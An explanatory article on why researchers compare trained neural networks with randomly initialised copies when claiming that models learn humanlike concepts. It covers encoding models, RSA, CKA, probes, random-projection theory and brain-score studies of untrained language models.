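# Untrained network baselines for claims that AI models learn humanlike concepts

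## What a claim of humanlike concepts measures

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic that use numbers called weights. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network does well at some task, such as naming objects or predicting the next word. For each input, every layer produces a pattern of activity, called its representation of that input. Neuroscientists and AI researchers compare these representations with human data (brain scans, judgments of similarity, the categories people sort things into). When the two match, researchers often conclude that the network has learned humanlike concepts.

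An untrained network is a check on that conclusion. It has the same architecture as the model under study, but its weights are drawn at random and never updated on data. Researchers run it through the same analysis as the trained model, and the resulting score is the untrained baseline. Such a network performs close to chance on the task itself. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models that take in both images and text. They answered 64 to 88 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with trained weights, but only 12 to 24 percent when the language model's weights were replaced with random values. Guessing gives 20 percent. The gap between trained and untrained networks is often much smaller on measures of humanlike representation, and sometimes there is none.

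The best-known precedent for this check is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They scanned it with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a common threshold for significance, but none did once the team corrected for having run thousands of tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of 260 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had skipped this correction.

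The parallel with the salmon is limited because an untrained network does respond to its input. The apparent activity in the salmon was noise, and a statistical correction removed it. An untrained network's score can reflect a real effect, which no such correction will remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats these as the harder cases, in which the effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network.

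### Three claims under one name

"The model has humanlike concepts" can mean three things. The readout claim is that information about a concept can be read from the model's activity, for example if a simple classifier can use that activity to separate animals from tools. The arrangement claim is that the model arranges concepts as people do, with a dog close to a wolf and far from a hammer. The learning claim is that the model acquired the readable information or the humanlike arrangement through training.

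A category can be read out from a layer even if the layer's overall arrangement does not group its members together. For example, a layer might separate animals from tools along one faint direction while, across all its units, its representation of a dog is closer to that of a hammer than to that of a wolf. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) distinguish decoding, which detects information about categories fixed in advance, from the full geometry of a representation. Finding either property does not show how it arose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a failure mode treating a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it.

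If an untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the learning claim is refuted, at least for that score, because training did not raise it. The readout claim still holds, since the information can be recovered from the trained model's activity. It is much less interesting, though, because a photograph already contains everything needed to tell an animal from a tool, and random layers may simply have passed that information along. The arrangement claim also holds as a description, since the model's distances still agree with the human ones. But the explanation for that agreement must lie in something the two networks share, either the architecture or the stimuli. For example, if every animal in the set is brown and every tool is grey, any system sensitive to colour will reproduce part of the human arrangement.

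When a trained network and an untrained one score equally, training did not improve the match to human concepts on that measure. It may still have changed the network, because two networks can reach the same score in different ways. How each measure works therefore matters a good deal.

### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

Most comparisons with the brain use an encoding model, a regression from network activity to brain responses. People read sentences or look at pictures in a scanner, and the network receives the same stimuli. Let $X$ be a table of network activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and $Y$ a table of brain responses with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel. Ridge regression, the usual choice, finds the weights $W$ that minimise

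$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. The researcher fits $W$ on some of the stimuli, predicts the responses to the others, and correlates prediction with measurement in each voxel. The brain score is the average (or median) of these correlations:

$$s = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r(\hat{y}_v,\, y_v).$$

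*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, for instance, split the sentences into five batches, fitted an unpenalized regression on four, and predicted the brain responses to the fifth, repeating this until each batch had been predicted once.

Testing the regression on held-out stimuli is essential, especially with random networks. A layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli, and an unpenalised regression can then reproduce the fitted responses exactly, almost regardless of what the units compute. Even with held-out stimuli, the regression can amplify a weak direction in the activity and mute a strong one. A brain score therefore shows that a linear map can recover the voxel responses from the network's activity, which is closer to a readout claim than to an arrangement claim.

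Brain data are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) computes it from repeated presentations of one stimulus:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{NP}{SP}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of repeats, $SP$ the variance that the stimulus drives and $NP$ the variance that is noise. With two repeats that correlate at $\rho$, the ratio $NP/SP$ is $1/\rho - 1$, and the formula turns into the one in *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts whole-brain responses to films: $r_{\max} = \sqrt{2/(1 + 1/\rho)}$. If two viewings of a film correlate at 0.25 in some region, the ceiling there is 0.63, and a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.63, or 0.47. Other studies estimate the ceiling from the agreement between different people, as in *Brain-LLM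 Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026).

The size of a reported effect depends on whether a paper uses correlation or explained variance. *TRIBE* reports an average normalized correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54 percent of the explainable variance, but the correlation must be squared to give the share of variance, which is about 29 percent. The same mistake distorts comparisons with untrained baselines. An untrained network with half the trained model's correlation explains a quarter as much variance, so "half" and "a quarter" can both describe one result. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't remove this discrepancy, because it increases the difference between the two networks without changing their ratio.

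### Comparing arrangements: RSA and CKA

A regression needs a fitted map because nobody knows which network unit corresponds to which voxel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the need for this map by comparing stimuli with one another inside each system. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method as a way of connecting brain recordings, behaviour and models. RSA takes three steps.

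1. For every pair of stimuli, compute how different the two activity patterns are, commonly as 1 minus their Pearson correlation.
2. Do the same for the brain region, or collect dissimilarities from people. In one common task participants drag pictures around a screen so that similar things lie close together.
3. Correlate the two lists of dissimilarities. With $n$ stimuli each list has $m = n(n-1)/2$ entries.

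Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks, since there is seldom reason to think that model and brain distances are related by a straight line. Spearman's correlation does this. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$.

Four photographs, of a robin, an owl, a spoon and a hammer, form six pairs. The numbers below are invented, and their ranks are in brackets.

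| Pair | People | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, owl | 0.10 (1) | 0.20 (1) | 0.02 (2) |
| spoon, hammer | 0.30 (2) | 0.35 (2) | 0.01 (1) |
| owl, spoon | 0.60 (3) | 0.75 (4) | 0.05 (4) |
| robin, spoon | 0.70 (4) | 0.60 (3) | 0.06 (5) |
| owl, hammer | 0.80 (5) | 0.80 (5) | 0.04 (3) |
| robin, hammer | 0.90 (6) | 0.90 (6) | 0.07 (6) |

The trained network swaps two neighbouring ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. For the untrained network they add up to 8, and $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. Its dissimilarities are tiny, since all four photographs produce nearly the same activity, but Spearman's correlation depends only on their order. And the order might have a dull cause. Suppose the photographer shot both birds against leaves and both tools on a white table. A network that responds to nothing but the background would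 then separate birds from tools. (Four stimuli are far too few for a real study; the software of Nili and colleagues wants at least 20 for its test that shuffles the stimulus labels.)

RSA has its own noise ceiling. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's dissimilarities and the mean of everyone else's; the upper bound uses a mean that includes that person. With few people, the upper bound is uninformative. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports an upper bound of 0.572 in the primary visual cortex, based on three subjects. Shuffling the stimulus labels separately for each subject, which destroys all real agreement, still gave an upper bound of 0.548.

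Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares arrangements, but it works on the similarities themselves and not on their ranks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. First subtract each unit's mean over the stimuli, so that every column of $X$ and $Y$ averages zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

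The numerator of CKA is the sum, over all pairs of stimuli, of the similarity in one system times the similarity in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating either representation, or multiplying all of it by a constant, does not change the value. Stretching some directions more than others does, because CKA, unlike regression, gives more weight to directions with more variance. Kornblith and colleagues justified this sensitivity by proving that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as stimuli. Such an index would give a wide random layer the same value as a wide trained one.

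### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to recover a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activity. The network's own weights stay fixed. For an activity pattern $h$, a linear probe computes one number per class and picks the largest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c).$$

A probe's score is usually its accuracy on examples it was not fitted on. Both probes and encoding models are fitted to data even when the network is untrained, so an "untrained" score on either measure still includes a fitted readout. RSA and CKA, in the forms given here, involve no fitting.

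A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, is a network trained without a chosen property. It learns to reconstruct another network's activity from a few active features in a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label these features.

### The increment

What training added on a measure is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{increment} = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}.$$

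In the example with the birds and tools it is 0.94 − 0.77, or 0.17. Papers more often compare the trained score with chance, and that comparison lumps two quantities together:

$$S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{chance}} = (S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}) + (S_{\text{untrained}} - S_{\text{chance}}).$$

Chance is the score of a system whose activity has no relation to the stimuli. An untrained network's activity does depend on the stimuli, so it can score above chance. If the property is already easy to recover from the input, the second bracket can account for nearly the whole sum. A trained model can then beat chance by a wide margin even when the increment is close to zero.

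*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested how well dimensions from vision models predict which of three objects people pick as the odd one out, where chance accuracy is 0.333. Dimensions that recur across trained models reached 0.438, and dimensions shared among untrained networks reached 0.352. Most of the trained models' 0.105 advantage over chance is therefore the increment from training (0.086), and the other 0.019 was there before training.

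*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, based on the activity of BERT, a language model from 2018, and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but in a formal test no layer scored significantly higher than the random copies. The later layers did tend to score higher, so the result doesn't show that training added nothing. It does show that beating guessing is not enough to conclude that a model learned the distinction.

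A tiny p-value also doesn't show that a model has learned humanlike concepts, because with enough data even a very small match can have one. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, untrained language networks had an average fMRI brain score of 0.019, with a p-value below $10^{-16}$.

Training sometimes raises the score by a large amount. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared Qwen 3.5 language models with the brains of people learning video games, and the trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as their randomly initialized copies. That is strong evidence of learning, but a ratio exaggerates the gain when the untrained score is close to zero, so it is safer to report the difference between the two scores.

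### What an untrained network keeps

An "untrained" language model has random weights but still contains a little information about language, because it keeps its tokenizer, the component that splits text into words and pieces of words. Developers normally build the tokenizer from counts over a large body of text, so common words tend to stay whole while rare ones break into several pieces.

An untrained network also keeps its connectivity. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit receives input from a small patch and the same filter applies everywhere, so neighbouring parts of a picture are represented by neighbouring units. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each word's representation mixes in those of other words. The network also keeps its nonlinearity, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Transformers add position signals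 that mark where each word stands in the text, and these differ between positions even when they are random numbers.

The last item on the list, initialization scale, is easy to overlook. It is the spread of the random starting weights, which researchers have to choose. In a transformer with very small weights, each word draws almost equally on all the words available to it, while larger weights make it draw mostly on a few. Two untrained networks with identical wiring can therefore have different representations. Leutenegger ran into this problem when comparing four ways of training the same vision network. Two of them started from weights with a spread about 2.4 times that of the untrained network, so their increments combine the effects of training and of a different starting scale.

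Some controls randomize only part of a model. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* redrew the weights of the language model and of the layer that connects it to the image encoder, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but did not redraw the encoder's weights. Such a baseline helps show what training did to the language side, but its score may still partly reflect what the encoder learned.

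## Why random weights preserve information about the input

An untrained layer multiplies its input by random numbers, but those numbers stay fixed once drawn, so every stimulus passes through the same transformation. Two nearly identical photographs therefore produce nearly identical outputs. For simple networks, researchers can calculate how much of the input's arrangement is preserved.

### Random projections and distance

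Consider a layer without its nonlinearity. Each of its $k$ units computes a random weighted sum of the input, an operation known as a random projection. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma limits how far such a projection has to distort distances. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove it in the following form. Take any $n$ points and any error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

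$$k \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3},$$

then some map $f$ into $k$ dimensions satisfies, for every pair of points $u$ and $v$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 .$$

One can find such a map by drawing a random projection and rescaling it. For any one pair, the chance that the squared distance falls outside the limits is at most $2/n^2$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one fails is at most $1 - 1/n$, and repeated draws will eventually succeed.

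Many small language models, including the smallest GPT-2, have layers 768 units wide. This is also the smallest width that satisfies the formula for 1,000 stimuli and an error of 30 percent in squared distance. A layer of that width can therefore represent 1,000 stimuli with the distances between all 499,500 pairs at most 16 percent too short or 14 percent too long. With Gaussian weights, the squared distance of a typical pair is off by only about 5 percent (the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/k}$). The required width doesn't depend on the size of the input, so it is the same for photographs with a thousand pixels or a million. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of stimuli, so a million stimuli would need 1,536 units.

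RSA or CKA on a random layer gives nearly the same result as on the raw input. If pixel distances between images already agree somewhat with human judgments, distances in the random layer will too.

### Angles in a random ReLU layer

Real layers also apply a nonlinearity, which bends the arrangement. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the effect of ReLU. If two inputs form an angle $t$, measured in radians, the cosine similarity of their representations in a very wide random layer is

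$$s(t) = \frac{1}{\pi}\bigl(\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t\bigr).$$

This formula is the arc-cosine kernel (a kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs). For an angle of 60 degrees, $t = \pi/3$, so $\sin t = 0.866$ and $(\pi - t)\cos t = 1.047$. They add up to 1.913, and dividing by $\pi$ gives 0.609. The second layer uses the same formula with the angle whose cosine is 0.609, which is 52.5 degrees.

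| Angle between inputs | Similarity of inputs | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.893 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.684 |
| 90° | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| 120° | −0.500 | 0.109 | 0.375 |

All the similarities rise because ReLU removes negative values, which confines the representations to one corner of the space. But their order stays the same in every column, and this holds in general because the derivative of $s$, $-(\pi - t)\sin t/\pi$, is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees. A pair at a wider angle therefore always ends up less similar.

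Rank-based RSA with cosine distance therefore gives an untrained network of this kind the same score as its raw input, however many layers it has, so any match to human judgments was already present in the stimuli.

The result assumes that the layers are fully connected and infinitely wide, with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and no bias terms. Cosine distance ignores the length of the input vectors, but with Euclidean distance, the network is guaranteed to preserve the order of distances only if all input vectors have the same length.

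In a layer of finite width, the random weights add noise to the angles. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, derived that for small angles, the variance of $\ln \sin^2 t$ after one layer is about $8/n$, where $n$ is now the number of units. At 768 units, the sine of the angle is off by about 5 percent per layer, and the errors build up with depth. Two pairs of inputs with nearly equal angles can then swap ranks, so a real untrained network's RSA score will be close but not identical to its input's score.

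The angles also shrink as the network gets deeper. In an infinitely wide network, they fall roughly as 1 over the number of layers. Jakub and Nica showed that finite width adds an exponential decline. For 12 layers of 768 units, this extra decline is less than 2 percent. In a very deep untrained network, every input produces almost the same output. Rank-based RSA cannot detect this collapse, as in the example with birds and tools.

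Because random weights preserve the similarities among inputs, two networks can look alike when they share only their stimuli. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to all the weights of a trained image network. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained network and a copy with further training on similar photographs reached only 0.95. The team then used regression to remove the part of each network's similarities that pixel similarity could predict. This lowered the random pair's CKA to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72.

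The correction relies on a linear relation between pixel similarity and network similarity. The arc-cosine formula is nonlinear, which may explain part of the remaining 0.43. The correction also didn't help much in deep layers. When Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from random pairs, corrected CKA identified every trained pair in the first four blocks but at most 4 percent in the last four.

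The readout claim depends on whether the input can be recovered from the layer. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that it can, up to an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of units. The error also depends on how many independent ways the inputs vary, and natural images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

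Cho and Saul's formula shows that random ReLU layers shrink the distance between dissimilar inputs more than the distance between similar ones, so they do not sharpen categories. For inputs of equal length, and after rescaling to keep that length, a pair 30 degrees apart keeps 94 percent of its distance, while a pair 90 degrees apart keeps 83 percent. Giryes and colleagues had claimed the opposite, which would mean that members of a class draw together without any training. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) documents several later papers that repeated the claim.

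### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks have more structure built in than a fully connected layer does, which helps them extract useful features even without training. In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues passed photographs through one layer of random convolutional filters, pooled the responses of neighbouring units, and fitted a linear classifier to the result. The classifier was 53 percent accurate on Caltech101, a benchmark of object photographs. Training the filters raised accuracy to only 54.2 percent.

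Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, set out to explain this. They analysed a unit that applies one filter at every position in a patch of the image, squares the responses and adds them up. The input that excites the unit most is a pattern of smooth stripes at whichever frequency is strongest in the filter:

$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{n}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi m v}{n} + \frac{2\pi s h}{n} + \varphi\right).$$

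Here $m$ and $s$ are the pixel's coordinates in a patch $n$ pixels wide, and $v$ and $h$ are the vertical and horizontal frequencies. Any filter has a strongest frequency, even one made of random numbers, and squaring boosts that frequency more than the others. So the unit is selective for stripes of a certain width and orientation. The phase $\varphi$ can take any value, which means that the stripes can slide sideways without changing the response. This gives the unit some tolerance to shifts. (The exact result needs a filter that wraps around the edges of the patch and whose strongest component is not plain brightness. For ordinary convolution, stripes are close to the best input.)

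To test the explanation, Saxe and colleagues removed the convolution by using a different random filter at each position. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on greyscale photographs of toys (the NORB dataset) and by 1.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The random networks still did better without convolution than a classifier fitted to raw pixels, so convolution explained only part of their advantage.

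On CIFAR-10, raw pixels scored 28.2 percent, the best random network 53.2 percent and the best trained network 59.5 percent, so about four fifths of the improvement over pixels required no learned filters. Training improved every architecture tested, but some trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. Saxe and colleagues suggested reporting random-weight scores, which are an untrained baseline, to separate the contribution of the architecture from that of learning.

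These were shallow networks tested on small images. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) repeated the test on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, by keeping the lowest layers of a deep network random. Performance dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. The paper leaves open whether other layer sizes or starting weights would have done better. Even if information survives several random layers, it may be in a form that the rest of the network cannot use.

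### Words as fixed random labels

Photographs can resemble one another as raw pixels, but a language model receives words as arbitrary numbers. It looks up each token, a word or piece of a word, in a table that holds one vector per token. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but each token gets the same vector every time it occurs, so the vectors preserve word identity.

In an untrained network, the similarity between two token vectors shows only whether the tokens are the same. Random vectors with 768 entries have a cosine similarity of about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so all pairs of different tokens start out almost equally unrelated. A wide random ReLU layer would raise the similarity of every such pair to about 0.318, while two occurrences of the same token would stay at 1.

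Giving each word a fixed random vector is enough to predict some brain activity. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 people as they listened to a 15,435-word audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Their baseline used no network, only a random vector of 768 numbers for each word. It predicted brain responses better than chance, with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most reliable voxels. An untrained LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word, did equally well, but untrained transformers did worse. The random layers of GPT-2 and BERT had evidently obscured the identity of each word, which was the only useful information in their input.

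*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that could cause this. In an untrained transformer, the nonlinearity pushes all representations towards a common direction, which depends on the seed, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging over the words of a text. The model therefore predicts the same few tokens repeatedly. Across random inputs, a small GPT-2's most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as in random sampling. The strength of the effect varies with the design. In a GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, one token made up as much as 10.2 percent of predictions, but in a small LLaMA-2 no token made up more than 0.09 percent. A direction common to all stimuli cannot distinguish them, and CKA removes it by subtracting each unit's mean, but the remaining differences can be small.

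In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and measured how well written descriptions of the features predicted where the features were active. In the largest model tested, randomized copies scored about as well as the trained original. But when the team broke the link between a token and its vector by using new random noise each time the token appeared, the score fell almost to chance, even though the rest of the model kept its trained weights. The features found in the randomized copies also tended to respond to just one token or a few.

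Other properties of a text can pass through random weights. For example, position signals can carry some information about sentence length. Heap and colleagues also suggest, based on a toy model, that random layers may preserve the sparse structure of language.

### What the fitted readout adds

Encoding models and probes also search the random features for useful combinations. Pasquiou and colleagues combined the word vectors with the activity of up to four layers. For a 4-layer model, this gave 3,840 features, which they fitted to about 2,100 scans. With more features than scans, an unpenalised regression could have fitted those scans exactly, so only the held-out scans are informative.

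An untrained network can predict held-out brain scans, while noise features unrelated to the stimuli would not. The network's features are random functions of the stimulus, so a relation between them and brain responses found in one half of a story can hold in the other half.

Ridge regression can be rewritten in a form that makes clear what such a model is doing. Its prediction for a new stimulus $x_*$ is

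$$\hat{y}(x_*) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x_*, x_i), \qquad a = (K + \alpha I)^{-1}y,$$

where $k$ is the inner product of two activity patterns, $K$ the table of these products for the stimuli used in fitting, $y$ the measured responses, and $\alpha$ the penalty. The network affects the prediction only through $k$. In a wide random ReLU network $k$ is the arc-cosine kernel, a fixed function of the inputs. The encoding model then predicts the response to a new photograph from the responses to photographs that resemble it.

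If the random word vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, and we ignore the delay of the fMRI signal, the predicted response to a word is the sum of the responses to its $n$ earlier occurrences, divided by $n + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the prediction is two thirds of the average response for a word heard 20 times, and one eleventh of the single response for a word heard once. The model is therefore a table of average responses, with the rarest words shrunk most towards zero. Pasquiou and colleagues likewise attribute the scores of untrained models to the brain responding similarly each time the same word occurs.

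A readout of this kind can perform about as well as a trained network if the task is easy enough. Cho and Saul fitted classifiers directly to the arc-cosine kernel, which is equivalent to using an infinitely wide random network. The task was to decide whether a rectangle in a small image was wider than it was tall. Their best version misclassified 22.36 percent of the test images, compared with 22.50 percent for a deep belief network, a trained model of the time. Engineers also use random features on purpose, in methods such as the "random kitchen sinks" covered in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021).

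A ridge regression penalty $\alpha$ chosen for the trained network could make the untrained one look worse than it is. Along a direction in which the stimuli have a total squared spread of $\lambda$, ridge regression keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha)$ of the unpenalized fit. In deep untrained networks the stimuli lie close together, so $\lambda$ is small and a given $\alpha$ shrinks the fit more. Pasquiou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing $\alpha$ separately for each model, person and voxel. They fitted on seven of the nine recording runs, compared ten values of $\alpha$ on the eighth, tested on the ninth, and rotated the runs.

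### What random weights cannot supply

Random layers can preserve similarities in the input, but they cannot add similarities that depend on meaning. These two kinds of similarity are hard to separate in vision because photographs of similar things often have similar image statistics. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined 20 untrained networks with different random weights and found dimensions that recurred in all of them, which they attribute to the statistics of the images. The dimensions shared by the trained versions were much easier to predict from brain activity.

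Similarity of meaning is easier to separate from similarity of input in language. "Sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing but have no token in common. An untrained model draws every token's vector from the same random distribution, so on average "sofa" is as far from "couch" as it is from "tax". The random layers that follow cannot change this. Two sentences that differ only in "sofa" and "couch" will have similar representations, but replacing "sofa" with "tax" gives an equally similar representation on average. For the same reason, an encoding model built on these random vectors cannot use the brain's response to "sofa" to predict its response to "couch" if "couch" occurs only in the held-out part of a story.

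Training can bring the two words together because similar words tend to follow them. *Context Staircase* (2026) tracked the token vectors of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters as it trained on 36 billion tokens. At first, the vectors' arrangement mostly reflected which tokens tend to come next, and later it reflected richer statistics of context. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), which used an artificial language with 48 types of token, the vectors recovered the semantic arrangement only to the extent that the model had learned to predict the next token accurately.

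Even after training, most pairs of token vectors remain nearly orthogonal. *Representational Capacity* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between all token vectors in many trained models and found a distribution centred close to zero, much like the random one before training. The main difference was a longer tail of high similarities between tokens with related meanings. Comparing the vectors of arbitrary word pairs could therefore miss most of what training added.

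## How well untrained language models predict brain responses

A large comparison in 2021 found that some untrained language models predict brain responses to sentences surprisingly well, and researchers still disagree about why.

### The finding and the inference to architecture

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 language models on recordings from the brain's language network. The network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. The recordings came from three existing datasets. In Pereira2018, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In Fedorenko2016, five people read 52 sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity. In Blank2014, five people listened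 in an fMRI scanner to stories of about five minutes each.

The team fitted an encoding model to each layer of each language model, divided each layer's score by the noise ceiling and reported the best layer's result. The ceilings were low (0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for Fedorenko2016 and 0.20 for Blank2014), so a perfect score on Pereira2018 means a correlation of only 0.32 with the measured responses. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, performed best overall, reaching nearly 100 percent of the ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016 and 32 percent on Blank2014.

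With random weights, GPT2-xl still averaged about 51 percent of the ceiling across the three datasets, only about 20 percent lower than with trained weights. These scores are correlations, so 51 percent of the ceiling on a single dataset corresponds to only about 26 percent of the explainable variance there. Across all the models, training improved the score by 53 percent on average, so a typical untrained model had about 65 percent of its trained score. Training helped most on Pereira2018. On the other two datasets, it made little difference to some models and lowered the scores of others.

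Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that architecture contributes substantially to how well a model matches the brain. Models that scored high before training tended to score high after it (r = 0.74), and features such as the number of layers predicted the brain score, while the size of the training dataset did not. The researchers suggested an analogy with human development, in which the cortex may already have a rich structure before a child learns any language. They likened engineers who try out architectures and keep the best ones to evolution.

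Three other results rule out some simpler explanations for the untrained models' scores. Random word vectors as wide as GPT2-xl's layers, with no network on top, reached less than 15 percent of the ceiling, so having many features was not enough to predict brain responses well. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no fitting, gave similar results for the untrained models. Few word sequences occurred in both the stimuli used for fitting and the held-out stimuli.

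The correlation of 0.74 is weaker evidence for brain-like architecture than it looks. The trained and untrained versions of a model have the same tokenizer, width and depth, and the team tested both on the same stimuli with the same regression. Anything in this setup that helps the regression predict brain responses will raise both scores, whether or not the brain does anything similar. The control with random word vectors doesn't combine the words of a sentence, so it can't show whether the transformer's way of combining them matters or whether any way would do. Schrimpf and colleagues speculated that an untrained transformer might compute little more than a smoothed average of word vectors, and proposed comparing it with models that compute such averages directly.

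### Where in the brain training helps

Pasquiou and colleagues pointed out that these datasets had very few participants, and that the 43 models differed in size, vocabulary and training text all at once. They therefore trained their own small models on the same text with the same vocabulary, and tested how well they predicted the brain responses of the 51 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*. The models were GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, and versions of an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT with one, two or four layers.

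| Model | Untrained score | Gain from training | Untrained share of trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.063 | 0.015 | 81% |
| LSTM | 0.063 | 0.031 | 67% |
| BERT | 0.056 | 0.044 | 56% |
| GPT-2 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 51% |

The untrained scores of BERT and GPT-2 are calculated from the reported differences between four-layer models, and the shares are approximate. Even so, they show that the untrained share depends heavily on the architecture. The transformers gained the most from training, and trained BERT scored higher than the trained LSTM. Unlike in the 2021 comparison, a high untrained score therefore did not predict a high trained score, although four kinds of model are too few to be sure. Going from one layer to four lowered untrained GPT-2's score by 0.006 but raised trained GPT-2's by 0.02.

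Pasquiou and colleagues found that the voxels untrained models predict best are mostly different from those where training helps most. They marked the top 10 percent of voxels by untrained score and the top 10 percent by gain from training. The LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT had 79 percent of voxels in common for the untrained scores and 75 percent for the gains. These two common regions overlapped by only 18 percent, compared with about 8 percent expected for unrelated regions of that size.

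The gains from training were largest at the edges of the core language regions, in the angular gyrus and the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex. The trained LSTM, which uses context, outperformed trained GloVe, which does not, in much the same areas. Training thus seems to add sensitivity to context in places where the untrained models were not at their best. If it had only strengthened an existing match, the areas with the largest gains should have largely coincided with those the untrained models predicted best. However, this mismatch could also arise because voxels that respond mainly to which word occurs leave little room for improvement once a model can identify the word.

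### How much training, and which untrained network

By the age of ten, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, far fewer than most language models train on. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* tested whether a model trained on that amount can predict brain responses in the Pereira2018 dataset as well as a fully trained one. The researchers trained four copies of a 12-layer GPT-2, one each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Prediction scores rose with the amount of text. At 100 million words, the score did not differ significantly from that of a fully trained GPT-2 (p = 0.99), while the untrained model and the two models trained on less text scored significantly lower.

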